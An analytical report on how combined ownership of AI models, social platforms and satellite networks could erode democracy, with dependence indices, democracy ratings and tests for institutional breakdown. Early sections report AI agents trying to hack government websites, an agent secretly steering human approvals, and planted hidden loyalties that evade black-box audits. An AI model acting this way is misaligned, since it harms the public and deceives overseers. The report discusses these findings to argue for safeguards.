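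Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

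Acceleration matters for the second step because it could turn a small lead into a large one. If one company worked at twice the old pace for a year while its rivals didn't speed up, it would gain a year of progress on them, and at 1.4 times the old pace it would gain about five months. But rivals are using AI too. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday.

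The AI race is close for now. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The true gap may be larger, because the leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

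Musk has the most complete combination of layers, but his AI is not the leading one. Anthropic, which has leading AI, owns no social network or satellites. Google comes closest to having everything, with YouTube, a cloud business and vast stores of data, but no single person controls it.

### Rivals, armies, unreliable models and insiders

Competition among AI companies is probably the best protection at present. If someone used one company's AI to plan a coup, officials and journalists could use another's to detect and resist it. This works only while no company is far ahead and the rivals remain independent. Anthropic rents processors from SpaceX, so even a company with its own models may need another owner's equipment.

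A company also has no army, and states control most armed force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a coup could come from within the state, through a president with personally loyal AI or through military systems with a hidden loyalty. But this would require armed forces to hand far more work to AI than they have so far. Until they do, soldiers can still refuse to take part. An AI supplier can also refuse to cooperate, though the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may punish it for refusing.

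Today's models would be risky for a plotter to rely on. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents at all the leading companies were involved in unintended incidents in 2026, and some agents tried to hack government websites. A plotter who had replaced his staff with such systems would have few people left to correct them. That might deter a careful person, but a reckless one might try anyway and end up with AI that nobody controls. Developers are also trying to make models more dependable for ordinary customers, which would help a plotter too.

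Insiders can expose a plot if they know about it. Daniel Berulis and Charles Borges could raise concerns about DOGE because they worked at the agencies whose data was involved. As AI takes over such jobs, fewer people will be able to notice a plot. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at leading AI companies review less than 0.01 per cent of what AI agents do internally. Other AI systems monitor most of the rest. Human approval can also become a formality. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86 per cent of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

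### Safeguards on loyalty and access

Developers could publish the instructions that govern their models, including a rule against helping anyone, even the company's own management, seize power unlawfully. Outsiders could then compare a model's behaviour with its rules. Auditors would still have to look for hidden loyalties, which published rules would not reveal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could examine models only from the outside detected few planted loyalties, while checks of the training data reliably found the examples used to create them. Effective audits therefore need access inside the company, and the owner should not be able to choose the auditor or edit the findings.

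Shared access would stop one group from having the best AI to itself. Courts, legislatures and public auditors could receive the same models as the executive, and the most dangerous uses could require approval from several people. Open-weight models spread access even more widely, but nobody can take them back from criminals who have downloaded them.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies list the decisions they will never leave to AI. They also suggest testing whether people reject deliberately flawed proposals, much as American airport security inserts fake weapons into screeners' X-ray images. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not specified which ones.

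Whistleblowers need a way to report concerns outside the company, especially when they suspect the owner. At SpaceX, an internal complaint about Musk would eventually reach a board whose members he can choose. California's 2025 AI transparency law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines those risks largely in terms of deaths and financial damage. It might not protect an employee who reports that a model secretly favoured its owner.

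None of these measures would stop the slower process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which nobody needs to hide anything. They suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it. A country that kept people in its courts and tax offices might also fall behind others that replaced them with AI, so these rules would work much better if many countries adopted them together.

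## Measuring ownership, dependence and democratic quality

Detecting the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would require figures collected year after year, because the loss would produce no single scandal to investigate. Economists have long measured market concentration, and political scientists score how democratic countries are. Dependence on a supplier has no established index, but a government could calculate one from its own contracts.

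### Concentration within a market

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). Economists square each company's percentage share of a market and add the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merged, the index would rise to 3,400. The American merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

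Suppose that social networks, AI models and satellite internet each have five companies of equal size, and that fifteen different people own them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 5 × 20² = 2,000 in each market. The owner of one satellite company then buys a social network and an AI developer. He now owns a company in all three markets, but each index is still 2,000 because no market has fewer competitors. SpaceX's purchase of xAI and X also had no effect on the index, since the companies sold mostly different things.

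Applying the same arithmetic to a single customer instead of a market comes closer to measuring the network of dependencies that concerns Marciniak. A ministry that relies equally on five services from five owners scores 2,000. If one owner supplies four of them, the ministry scores 80² + 20² = 6,800. Weighting the services equally is crude, because a ministry can manage for a week without its social media account much more easily than without its satellite link.

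Either calculation requires deciding who owns what. Counting Musk's 46 per cent of SpaceX's shares would understate his control of the company, so the controlling vote is a better guide. That test doesn't identify a single owner for TikTok's American business, because none of its investors controls it alone.

### Prat's index of media power

Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University, proposed an index for media owners in *Media Power* (2018). It counts voters' attention instead of sales, so an owner's newspapers, channels and websites all go into one figure. If a voter follows four news sources and one owner has two of them, that owner has half of her attention. The average over all voters is the owner's attention share, *a*. The index is

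π = a / (1 − a) if a is less than one half, and 1 otherwise.

π is the largest margin of defeat that the owner could turn into a victory. Suppose 10 per cent of voters get all their news from one owner, 30 per cent get a third of it from him, and the rest get none. His attention share is 0.10 + 0.30 × ⅓ = 0.20, and π is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. He could rescue a candidate who would otherwise have lost by 25 points, or 37.5 per cent to 62.5. His outlets report only good news about the candidate, so support rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.50, which is a tie.

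Prat's index assumes a worst case in which voters believe whatever they read, never suspect that a source is biased, and give each source equal weight, while other outlets report honestly and do not try to counter the owner's message. Real voters are harder to sway. As prime minister, Berlusconi controlled six of Italy's seven national channels, which would have given him an index of 1 if Italians had followed only television, but he still lost the 2006 election. The index is therefore useful as an upper limit on an owner's influence. An owner with an index of 0.02 could decide only the closest elections by slanting the news, while a high index is a reason to look for evidence of actual influence.

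Platforms make it harder to attribute a voter's attention to a particular owner. If a voter reads two newspapers only through links on X, researchers could attribute all her attention either to the newspapers that wrote the articles or to Musk, whose platform chose which ones she saw. The experiments on X's feed suggest that this selection matters, so a careful study would report both measures. The index also leaves out power that doesn't depend on influencing voters, such as the power to cut off an army's communications.

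### Three measures of dependence

That kind of power depends on how badly a government would cope without the supplier. Three quantities describe most of it. The first is the time *T* needed to replace the supplier, counted until a substitute performs the function acceptably and not merely until someone signs a contract. The second is the share *s* of a public function that rests on the supplier. The third is the notice *N* that the supplier must give before withdrawing. If T is longer than N, the government loses the equivalent of

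s × (T − N)

days of the whole function. If N is longer, it loses nothing.

The next table applies this to an imaginary army that buys satellite links from one main supplier. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Function | Share on the supplier | Days to replace | Days of notice | Days of full function lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links between headquarters | 50% | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Steering interceptor drones | 90% | 540 | 0 | 486 |
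| Backup for military hospitals | 20% | 20 | 30 | 0 |

A single figure for "satellite dependence" would hide the difference between the drones and the hospitals. The army can also use the calculation to compare remedies. A contract with 180 days' notice would reduce the loss for the drones from 486 days to 324. Moving half of the drone traffic to a second supplier would reduce it to 243, and doing both would reduce it to 162. Moving the traffic is the harder remedy for Ukraine because the alternatives to Starlink are small or years away.

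A notice period helps only if the supplier respects it. Regardless of what the contract promised Washington, a realistic estimate of N for Ukraine's drones in October 2026 would have been zero.

T is the hardest of the three to estimate. According to Marciniak, a customer adapts its data, workflows, security procedures and staff skills to one provider, and has to change them all when it leaves. Officials who chose the supplier may understate the difficulty of leaving, while the supplier has an interest in exaggerating it. A government could learn more by running part of a service on the substitute for a weekend and recording what fails.

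The formula treats every lost day as equally harmful, which is wrong for most public functions. Two days without air defence can be worse than two months without a tax website. The formula also leaves out the harm to the supplier from a break. SpaceX would suffer too if it broke with Washington, whereas Ukraine had little it could withhold from SpaceX.

### How V-Dem scores the United States

V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that covers 179 countries. Typically five or more researchers who know a country well answer each question about it, such as how far the government censors the media or whether officials follow the rules. V-Dem combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers elections, civil liberties and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

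The United States' score on this index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. V-Dem puts the 2025 score between 0.51 and 0.62, a range that has a 68 per cent chance of containing the true value. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 show a larger drop from the year before. The largest drop was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) breaks the American decline down by institution. The United States fell from 20th to 51st place. Its score for legislative constraints on the executive dropped from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in over a century, while its score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. This fits what happened with DOGE, when judges issued orders within weeks and the Republican Congress did little. Experts rate the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025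 figure is still based on the 2024 vote. The next edition will include the 2026 midterms.

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports more frequent ratings. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, asks colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then recovered to 60 by July 2026, when 568 experts took part. The same experts had recently given Poland 63, Mexico 60 and Canada 88. In July, 55 per cent said the United States had fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41 per cent chose unfair elections with weak checks. In October, Bright Line Watch surveyed another 492 experts and again reported a partial rebound from the 2025 low.

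Other organisations agree that democracy in the United States declined in 2025, but not on how much. In Pew Research Center's comparison of three ratings, V-Dem's fell by 18 per cent of its scale. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, lowered the country from 84 to 81 out of 100, or 3 per cent of its scale, and the Economist Intelligence Unit lowered it from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10, or 2 per cent. V-Dem's index gives great weight to limits on the executive, where most of the change took place. The decline is well supported, but a claim that the country lost a quarter of its democracy in a year depends on the choice of index.

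Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rates areas of American democracy separately instead of giving one overall score. For July to October 2026, it rated one area as stable, five as under pressure and two as of serious concern. Separate ratings are more useful than a single score for studying how owners affect democracy, because pressure on the press and pressure on elections need different explanations.

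### Do experts score the country or the mood?

All these ratings depend on judgement. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at indicators that require less judgement, such as whether incumbents lose elections and how many journalists are killed. Worldwide, these indicators had been stable for a decade while the expert scores declined. According to *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, one of several replies, Little and Meng offered two explanations. Would-be autocrats may have learned to avoid the cruder methods that these indicators record, or constant news about threats to democracy may have made experts harsher. Little and Meng thought both possible but leaned towards the second.

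Having several experts answer each question does not solve this problem. Suppose five experts would each give a country 3 out of 4, but after a year of alarming news they all give it 2.5. The average falls by half a point although nothing in the country has changed, and the published margin of error does not widen because the experts still agree as closely as before. Ordinary Americans do reassess the past in this way. Democrats rated US democracy at 62 in 2024, but when Bright Line Watch asked them in July 2026 to rate that same year, they gave it 52. Experts may be more careful, although Bright Line Watch adjusts their forecasts of particular events for a "record of excess pessimism".

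V-Dem's researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues) that a measure must balance the risk of bias against the risk of leaving out much of what democracy means. Freedom House, whose ratings cover civil liberties as well as electoral competition, made a similar point in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* supported Little and Meng, suggesting that disappointed observers had mistaken an end to democracy's expansion for a decline. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* used observable facts to predict what the subjective scores should be, and found no change or a modest decline in the world average.

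Little and Meng wrote in their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), that everyone in the debate accepts that backsliding is happening in at least some countries. Stable world averages cannot show that democracy in the United States or Hungary stayed the same.

Objective indicators are a particularly poor guide to the effects of private ownership. Montesinos could buy Peru's television channels without killing a reporter, and Orbán's allies could buy newspapers while Hungary still held elections on schedule. Experts are more likely to notice such changes, but their ratings are also the data that a shared mood could distort most. Researchers can reduce this problem by pairing each rating with records that experts do not produce, such as the number of subpoenas a legislature issues or the share of state advertising that goes to pro-government outlets.

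### Does market power weaken democracy?

The economist Seda Basihos makes the most direct attempt to link the two kinds of measurement. *(Market) power is (political) power!* (Basihos, 2025) compares 80 countries from 1990 to 2019. She measures market power by the markup, the price of a product divided by the cost of making one more unit. If a company sells a product for €12 and one more unit costs €10 to make, the markup is 1.2. Countries where markups rose tended to become less democratic, and she attributes about a quarter of the democratic decline to rising market power. On the website ProMarket, she argues that concentration gives giant companies political power, which then erodes democracy.

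The figure of a quarter comes from multiplying the estimated rise in markups by their estimated effect on democracy scores, then dividing by the total fall in scores. In an invented example, average democracy scores fall by 0.04, markups rise by 0.10, and each 0.10 rise in markups lowers the score by 0.01. Market power then accounts for 0.01 of the 0.04, or a quarter. If the true effect were between 0.002 and 0.018 instead of exactly 0.01, the share could be anywhere from 5 to 45 per cent. The figure is also an average, so it does not mean that market power caused a quarter of the decline in any particular country.

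Democratic decline can also increase market power. Once a government has weakened its courts and regulators, it can shield its friends from competition law, as Hungary's did with KESMA, and let them raise prices. A financial crisis could also cause both, by bankrupting small companies and driving voters to parties that dislike independent courts. Basihos corrects for such problems statistically, but such a correction normally needs an outside factor that changes market power and affects democracy only through market power, and few economy-wide shocks meet that condition.

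Timing also makes it hard to apply her result to the United States today. Markups across an economy change slowly, and they cannot have risen enough between 2024 and 2025 to explain a drop of 0.18. The change of president is the obvious cause of the sudden part of the decline. Market power might still have made the country more vulnerable beforehand, but a study that ends in 2019 cannot show whether it did.

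One step in the argument, that concentration should increase lobbying, has been tested more directly. In an industry of ten equal companies, a law worth $100 million to the industry brings each company $10 million. If lobbying for it costs $15 million, none of them will pay for it alone, but a monopolist would because it would receive the full $100 million. Sepehr Shahshahani and Nolan McCarty tested this idea in *Economic Concentration and Political Advocacy, 1999–2017* (2023), using the lobbying records of American public companies, and found little evidence that growing concentration increased lobbying or concentrated it among fewer companies.

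Their finding weakens the simplest version of Basihos's mechanism but does not refute her argument. Lindblom argued that officials defer to business even without lobbying, and a platform owner can speak to voters directly. Companies can also act together without a common owner. In *Enemy of the (democratic) state*, a study of 120 countries, Katic and Mizruchi argue that concentrated economic power may deter democracy and goes together with business unity. But these alternatives are harder to observe than lobbying, and a theory should lose some credibility if its defenders answer every failed test by pointing to a less visible channel.

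In *The Market Power of Technology* (2023), the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz argues that technology is the main source of market power. Innovators earn a temporary monopoly through patents and know-how. In his account, the leaders then extend it by improving their products, buying challengers and combining technologies, so market power keeps growing unless governments intervene. The resulting fortunes pay for political influence, which makes intervention less likely. Kurz measures market power by how far the market value of companies exceeds the capital they use.

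SpaceX's apparent market power depends heavily on how it is measured. At the offering price the company was worth about $1.8 trillion, nearly a hundred times its 2025 revenue, so Kurz's method would give it enormous market power. But its AI segment, which includes X, made a large loss that year and is unlikely to raise a country's average markup. Kurz's figure may be too high, because investors may have been paying for future profits that never arrive. The markup can also understate an owner's power if he accepts losses on a platform because he values its influence. Neither measure reflects the common ownership of the platform and the satellites.

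The cross-country studies make it plausible that concentrated business power harms democracy, but they provide very little evidence about combined ownership of platforms, AI and infrastructure. To study that, researchers would need a record of who controlled each layer in each country and when, which they could not reconstruct from average markups.

### Concessions nobody asked for

None of these indices measures the deference that Lindblom described, in which officials spare a company without being asked. This deference leaves no donation, meeting or lobbying report to count, and a minister might sincerely describe a decision to spare a company as a matter of priorities.

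V-Dem partly addresses this problem for the press by asking experts how much journalists and editors censor themselves. The American score has worsened significantly since 2023. Nord and colleagues mention that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and the owner of The Washington Post, stopped the newspaper from endorsing Kamala Harris in 2024. They think such events probably explain why the country's score for free expression began to fall before Trump took office. Bezos said endorsements make newspapers look biased. His other companies sell to the government, which gave him a reason to avoid a quarrel with a future president, but nobody has shown that Trump threatened him or that he acted for that reason.

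Regulators' inaction is harder to measure. Suppose an agency normally opens a case after one in five serious complaints, but 30 complaints about a company that supplies the army lead to only two cases, four fewer than expected. The agency may have held back, or the complaints may have been weaker than usual. Comparing the years before and after the army came to rely on the company would help to distinguish these explanations, provided people kept complaining. People who expect an agency to do nothing eventually stop complaining, which makes the company's record look better.

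## Tests that tell strain from breakdown

When people stop complaining because they expect a regulator to do nothing, the regulator has even less reason to act. Some political scientists think whole democracies depend on such expectations. If they are right, a democracy could weaken slowly for years and then suddenly become very hard to repair.

### Why a threshold might exist

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem. A ruler who breaks the rules can usually survive the anger of a few people, but not of most people at once. Officials therefore respect limits on their power only while doing so is in their interest, which depends on whether enough citizens would act together against a violation.

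Citizens struggle to coordinate protests when each sees only a small part of what the government does. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argues that regular elections help because everyone knows when a vote is due, so a ruler who cancels it or rigs it blatantly gives everyone the same signal to protest. In a related model, Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, find that citizens can make leaders respect even close results if they know enough about one another's preferences. A platform owner could weaken this protection without changing anyone's opinion, by making an opinion seem less common than it is.

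In a hypothetical country, 20 per cent of people would resist an unlawful act whatever others did, and 20 per cent never would. The other 60 per cent resist only if they expect at least half the population to resist. If they expect that, 80 per cent of the population resists, and if they don't, only 20 per cent does, so either expectation proves correct. The next table shows what happens when the government frightens more people into never resisting, and then stops.

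| Share who never resist | Share resisting if everyone else decides alone | Share resisting if most wait for others |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 45% | 55% | 55% |
| 51% | 49% | 20% |
| Back to 20% | 80% | 20% |

Resistance declines steadily under pressure when people decide alone, and recovers as soon as the pressure eases. But if most people wait for others, a small increase in fear cuts resistance from 55 to 20 per cent, and it stays there after the fear has gone because everyone still expects the others to stay at home. Only something that changes those expectations can restore it, such as a landslide election or a video that the whole country sees. Khomyanin and Prüfer's erosion spiral can also reach a point of no return, even without a coordination problem.

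Evidence of such thresholds in real politics is thin. Chung, Chew and Lai (2016), in *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion*, studied American presidential elections from 1980 to 2012 and report that when a party's popularity had collapsed, regaining its earlier attractiveness was not enough to restore it, as a threshold would predict. But that period contains only nine elections, and a party's popularity is not a democratic check.

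*Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) tracks countries through V-Dem's data from 1900 to 2021. Countries tended to change little for long periods and then jump, as Germany did in 1933 and Chile in 1973. However, a model in which both the jumps and the waiting times between them are random reproduced the pattern of the last three decades very well. A sudden collapse therefore does not prove that pressure had been building towards a threshold.

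### Why statistical warnings are unreliable

A system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which scientists call critical slowing down. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues made it widely known as a possible warning sign in a 2009 article in *Nature*. The simplest model of it is a first-order autoregression, in which each year's value depends on the year before. Let x_t be the distance of a country's democracy score from its usual level in year t:

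x_t = ρx_{t−1} + ε_t.

Here ε_t is a random shock with variance σ², and ρ (unrelated to the ρ in Khomyanin and Prüfer's model) is the share of last year's deviation that remains. If ρ is 0.5, an eighth of a shock is left after three years. If ρ is 0.9, almost three-quarters is left. Shocks that fade slowly pile up, so the score also swings more widely. Its variance is

σ² / (1 − ρ²),

which rises from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ² as ρ goes from 0.5 to 0.9. A country approaching a threshold should therefore show a rising ρ and a rising variance.

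Democracy scores usually come out once a year, which is far too seldom to estimate ρ reliably. With 20 yearly observations and a true ρ of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about √(0.75/20) = 0.19. If researchers raised an alarm whenever the estimate exceeded 0.7, a safe country with a ρ of 0.5 would set it off about 15 per cent of the time. If all 179 countries that V-Dem covers were equally safe, about 27 would cause false alarms. The researchers would also miss about half of the countries whose ρ had risen to 0.7. Raising the alarm level to 0.82 would cut false alarms to 5 per cent, but miss about three-quarters of those countries. SpaceX has owned X for less than a year, so there is no useful series for the effect of that merger.

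Testing warning signs only on past collapses makes them seem more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations in an environment that never deteriorated. Of the 266 populations they examined that died out purely by chance, many showed rising variance or autocorrelation beforehand. A population that happens to collapse has usually just had a run of bad luck, which looks like slower recovery from shocks. The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the chance that an innocent person matches the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. A study of Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela could make the same mistake unless it also counted countries that showed the same signs and stayed democratic.

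In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings call the error rates of common early warning indicators "quite severe" even under favourable assumptions. Some collapses give no warning because a large outside shock causes them, or because conditions change too fast for a trend to appear. In *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019), Titus and Gelbaum describe systems in which variance and autocorrelation fall before a shift instead of rising. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) adds that a lack of clear signals is not evidence of safety. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports disappointing results even for beehives, where a sensor can record temperature around the clock.

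Researchers can partly avoid the problem of short records by comparing many places at one moment, using the approach in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026). They could also measure directly how well a check recovers. Suppose courts issue 400 orders a year to large companies, and the share obeyed within 30 days falls from 90 to 80 per cent. The standard error of that change is about 2.5 percentage points, so a year of data would be enough to detect it. The fall would show that the courts were under more strain, but not how close they were to breakdown.

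### How often democracies break down and recover

Past rates of democratic breakdown give a rough idea of the danger. In research on these rates, "breakdown" means a country no longer counts as a democracy. A country can meet that standard before every lawful remedy has failed. Hungary met it in 2018, and its voters still removed the government in 2026.

In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), Treisman estimated the risk of democratic breakdown from a country's income, growth, democratic experience and similar factors. Leaving aside foreign occupations, he found that no democracy had failed with an income above about $26,000 a head or after more than 52 years of democracy. The United States was far beyond both limits. He put its yearly risk at 0.04 per cent on one common measure of democracy and 0.6 per cent on Freedom House's. If those risks stayed constant, the chance of a breakdown within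 20 years would be about 0.8 per cent and 11 per cent respectively. Treisman warned against taking the exact numbers too seriously, but in his published article, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), he again called the American risk extremely low.

A democracy's odds of survival look much worse once a decline has begun. Nord and Lindberg (2025), of the V-Dem Institute, counted 99 episodes since 1900 in which a democracy became significantly less democratic. About 80 per cent ended in breakdown, as did 40 of the 49 episodes since 1994 with a known outcome.

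These findings are compatible because Treisman asks how often any democracy fails, while Nord and Lindberg consider only those already in serious decline. Neither figure fits the United States today, because Treisman's estimates predate the sharp decline of 2025 and most of the countries in the V-Dem count were poorer or had less democratic experience. Treisman's models also don't include private control of platforms or satellites. In a later interview, Gultasli's *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, Treisman said the core issue was whether American checks and civil society could withstand the president's drive for more power.

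Many countries recover from democratic decline, but usually after democracy has broken down. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) found that 48 per cent of all declines since 1900 were reversed, and 70 per cent of those in the last 30 years. Their count includes declines that began in autocracies. Of the 44 reversed declines that began in democracies, 39 involved a period of autocracy before the recovery.

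Democratic recoveries often don't last. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) covers countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994. Nearly 90 per cent failed to keep their restored level of democracy for five years. Only Mali and Malawi managed it, and both then stopped being democracies again. Recoveries fail partly because officials appointed by the old government stay in their posts, and partly because new leaders like the powers they inherit. Hungary's recovery can't meet the five-year standard before 2031.

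Such a verdict can go out of date quickly. In January 2025 Nord and Lindberg listed the United States, Brazil and Poland as countries that had stopped a decline before breakdown. A year later, in V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord and colleagues reported that the United States had lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years.

### Five questions to ask of a dispute

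Base rates describe whole countries, so they cannot show whether a particular court or legislature still restrains a particular owner. The five tests below combine ideas from the theories and cases. They are not an established method, and nobody has checked how well they would have predicted past breakdowns.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is a binding order obeyed, and how soon? | The owner or official complies by the deadline | Defiance continues, or the government removes the obligation |
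| Can oversight establish who decided? | Investigators obtain records naming the person | The people involved blame one another and keep the records |
| Can the state withdraw its custom? | It can switch or do without before losing an important function | It has no adequate substitute |
| Can the owner's side lose an election and accept it? | The losers hand over power | They rig, cancel or overturn the vote |
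| Does the harm reverse once a check acts? | The earlier position returns | The damage continues after the remedy |

A result between strain and breakdown is partial, and a test that nobody has yet tried is unresolved. Where the government pressures an owner, the first test is whether officials obey the courts, and the fourth concerns the governing party. The election result is the same for all the American cases and is partial for now, because Republicans lost both chambers in the 2026 midterms but the new Congress does not sit until January.

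| Case | Order obeyed? | Decision traced? | Custom withdrawable? | Defeat accepted? | Harm reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's satellite links, 2026 | Unresolved: Congress has sent only letters | Fail: no answer after almost eight weeks | Fail: no substitute for steering interceptors | Partial: US midterms, in which Ukrainians had no vote | Partial: links returned, but Kyiv reported new limits |
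| Brazil and X, 2024 | Partial: X obeyed only after a ban | Pass: Musk defied the court openly | Pass: few people outside remote areas relied on Starlink | Partial: Bolsonaro lost in 2022, but supporters stormed Congress | Pass: X blocked the accounts |
| EU and X, 2023–26 | Partial: X has a plan, with an audit due in 2027 | Partial: X left Grok out of its risk reports | Pass: the Commission no longer advertised on X | Unresolved: no comparable election | Unresolved: X is still carrying out its plan |
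| X's feed, Grok and donations, 2023–26 | Unresolved: an appeals court suspended the order on Musk's Texas messages | Partial: xAI publishes Grok's instructions, but X withholds feed settings | Pass: agencies can buy other AI models | Partial: US midterms | Partial: xAI withdrew some instructions, but the feed's effect on whom users follow persists |
| DOGE, 2025–26 | Fail: staff kept access to Social Security data despite an order | Partial: auditors identified staff, but agencies withheld records | Pass: Musk left and the temporary body closed | Partial: US midterms | Unresolved: staff may still hold copies |
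| TikTok's sale, 2025–26 | Partial: the sale came a year late | Pass: Trump approved it openly | Partial: the Pentagon has other cloud suppliers, but Oracle also runs health records | Partial: US midterms | Unresolved: no test of the feed before and after |
| CBS and its owners, 2024–26 | Unresolved: no known ruling on the FCC's conditions | Partial: the promises are public, the reasons for settling are not | Pass: the state needs no service from CBS | Partial: US midterms | Unresolved: the conditions remain |
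| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Pass: the wider bans stayed blocked | Pass: the lawsuit produced a memo and e-mails | Pass: the Pentagon had other suppliers | Partial: US midterms | Partial: one designation remains |
| xAI's turbines, 2026 | Unresolved: no ruling yet | Pass: the Justice Department intervened openly | Pass: the military can buy other AI models | Partial: US midterms | Unresolved: no ruling yet |
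| Italy, 1984–2013 | Partial: a decree overrode judges in 1984, but a conviction stood in 2013 | Pass: Berlusconi's ownership was public | Pass: the state needed no service from Mediaset | Pass: he left office after defeats | Partial: he kept Mediaset |
| Peru, 1997–2000 | Fail: Montesinos bribed the judges | Partial: a leak exposed him, not an investigation | Pass: the state was buying favours, not a vital service | Fail: Fujimori took a disputed third term | Pass: the regime fell and prosecutions followed |
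| Hungary, 2010–26 | Fail: the government exempted KESMA from competition rules | Pass: the owners were known | Pass: the state can stop its advertising | Pass: Fidesz lost and left office | Partial: media reform is unfinished |

Failing one test shows that a check did not work on that occasion. The failure counts as breakdown only if no other lawful means can correct it, so the election result matters most. Peru and Hungary both failed the first test, but Hungarians could still remove their government at the next election. In Peru the courts and the election had both failed, and it took a leaked video to bring the government down. Of the twelve cases, Peru before September 2000 best fits the definition of breakdown.

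The Ukrainian case is the only one that fails the test of whether the provider can be replaced. It also fails the test of whether anyone can find out who made the decision. Congress could fix the second failure in January by issuing a subpoena, but Ukraine would still have no alternative satellite network.

DOGE's worst result concerns a court order. A new majority in Congress can repair only part of the damage, because a subpoena cannot recover copied data. Nord and Lindberg also report that legislatures can do very little to stop a decline once it has started, but that a strong judiciary makes breakdown less likely.

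Some of these grades are debatable. Brazil could pass the first test because X complied within weeks, or fail it because X defied the court until it lost its audience. Two people should grade each case separately, using rules fixed beforehand, and publish their disagreements. Adding up the passes would be a mistake, because a country with four passes and no honest elections is in more danger than one with four partial results.

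### What the tests would miss

Two of the tests produce results late, because elections come only every few years and nobody can see whether harm reverses until a check has acted. By then the owner may have gained a position that is hard to undo, as Berlusconi did when parliament legalised his television network.

A regulator's compliance rate can rise because the regulator has become weaker. Suppose it issues 20 orders to a satellite company and the company obeys 18, or 90 per cent. The next year the regulator is afraid of losing the service, so it issues only the ten orders the company minds least. The company obeys them all, and compliance rises to 100 per cent. Counting the orders the regulator considered but dropped would help reveal the problem, if it kept a record of them.

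A court that companies obey is also not necessarily healthy. After a government has dismissed independent judges, as Turkey's did, companies may immediately obey the judges who remain, and the court would pass the first test while serving the people it should restrain. Grading therefore requires a separate assessment of how judges get and keep their posts. The same caution applies to Brazil, where critics object to the orders themselves.

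The twelve cases are also famous disputes, so, like the extinct populations, they cannot show how often checks fail in general. A random sample of government contracts and court orders would give a better estimate.

### Rehearsing an emergency

A government can run some of these tests before a real dispute arises. Besides planned weekend trials of a substitute, it could disconnect a small, non-critical office from its main satellite supplier once a month without warning. An auditor would record how many hours the office took to resume work on the substitute. The auditor could also ask who authorised the disconnection, and give officials and the supplier 48 hours to produce the name and the logs. If nobody could answer during a drill, Congress would be unlikely to get an answer in a crisis.

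Courts and regulators could rehearse too. A regulator could draft an order against its country's most important supplier and have lawyers, engineers and the ministries that use the service work out what would happen the day after it was issued. If the ministries urged the regulator not to issue such an order, that would reveal a dependence that doesn't appear in records of past disputes.

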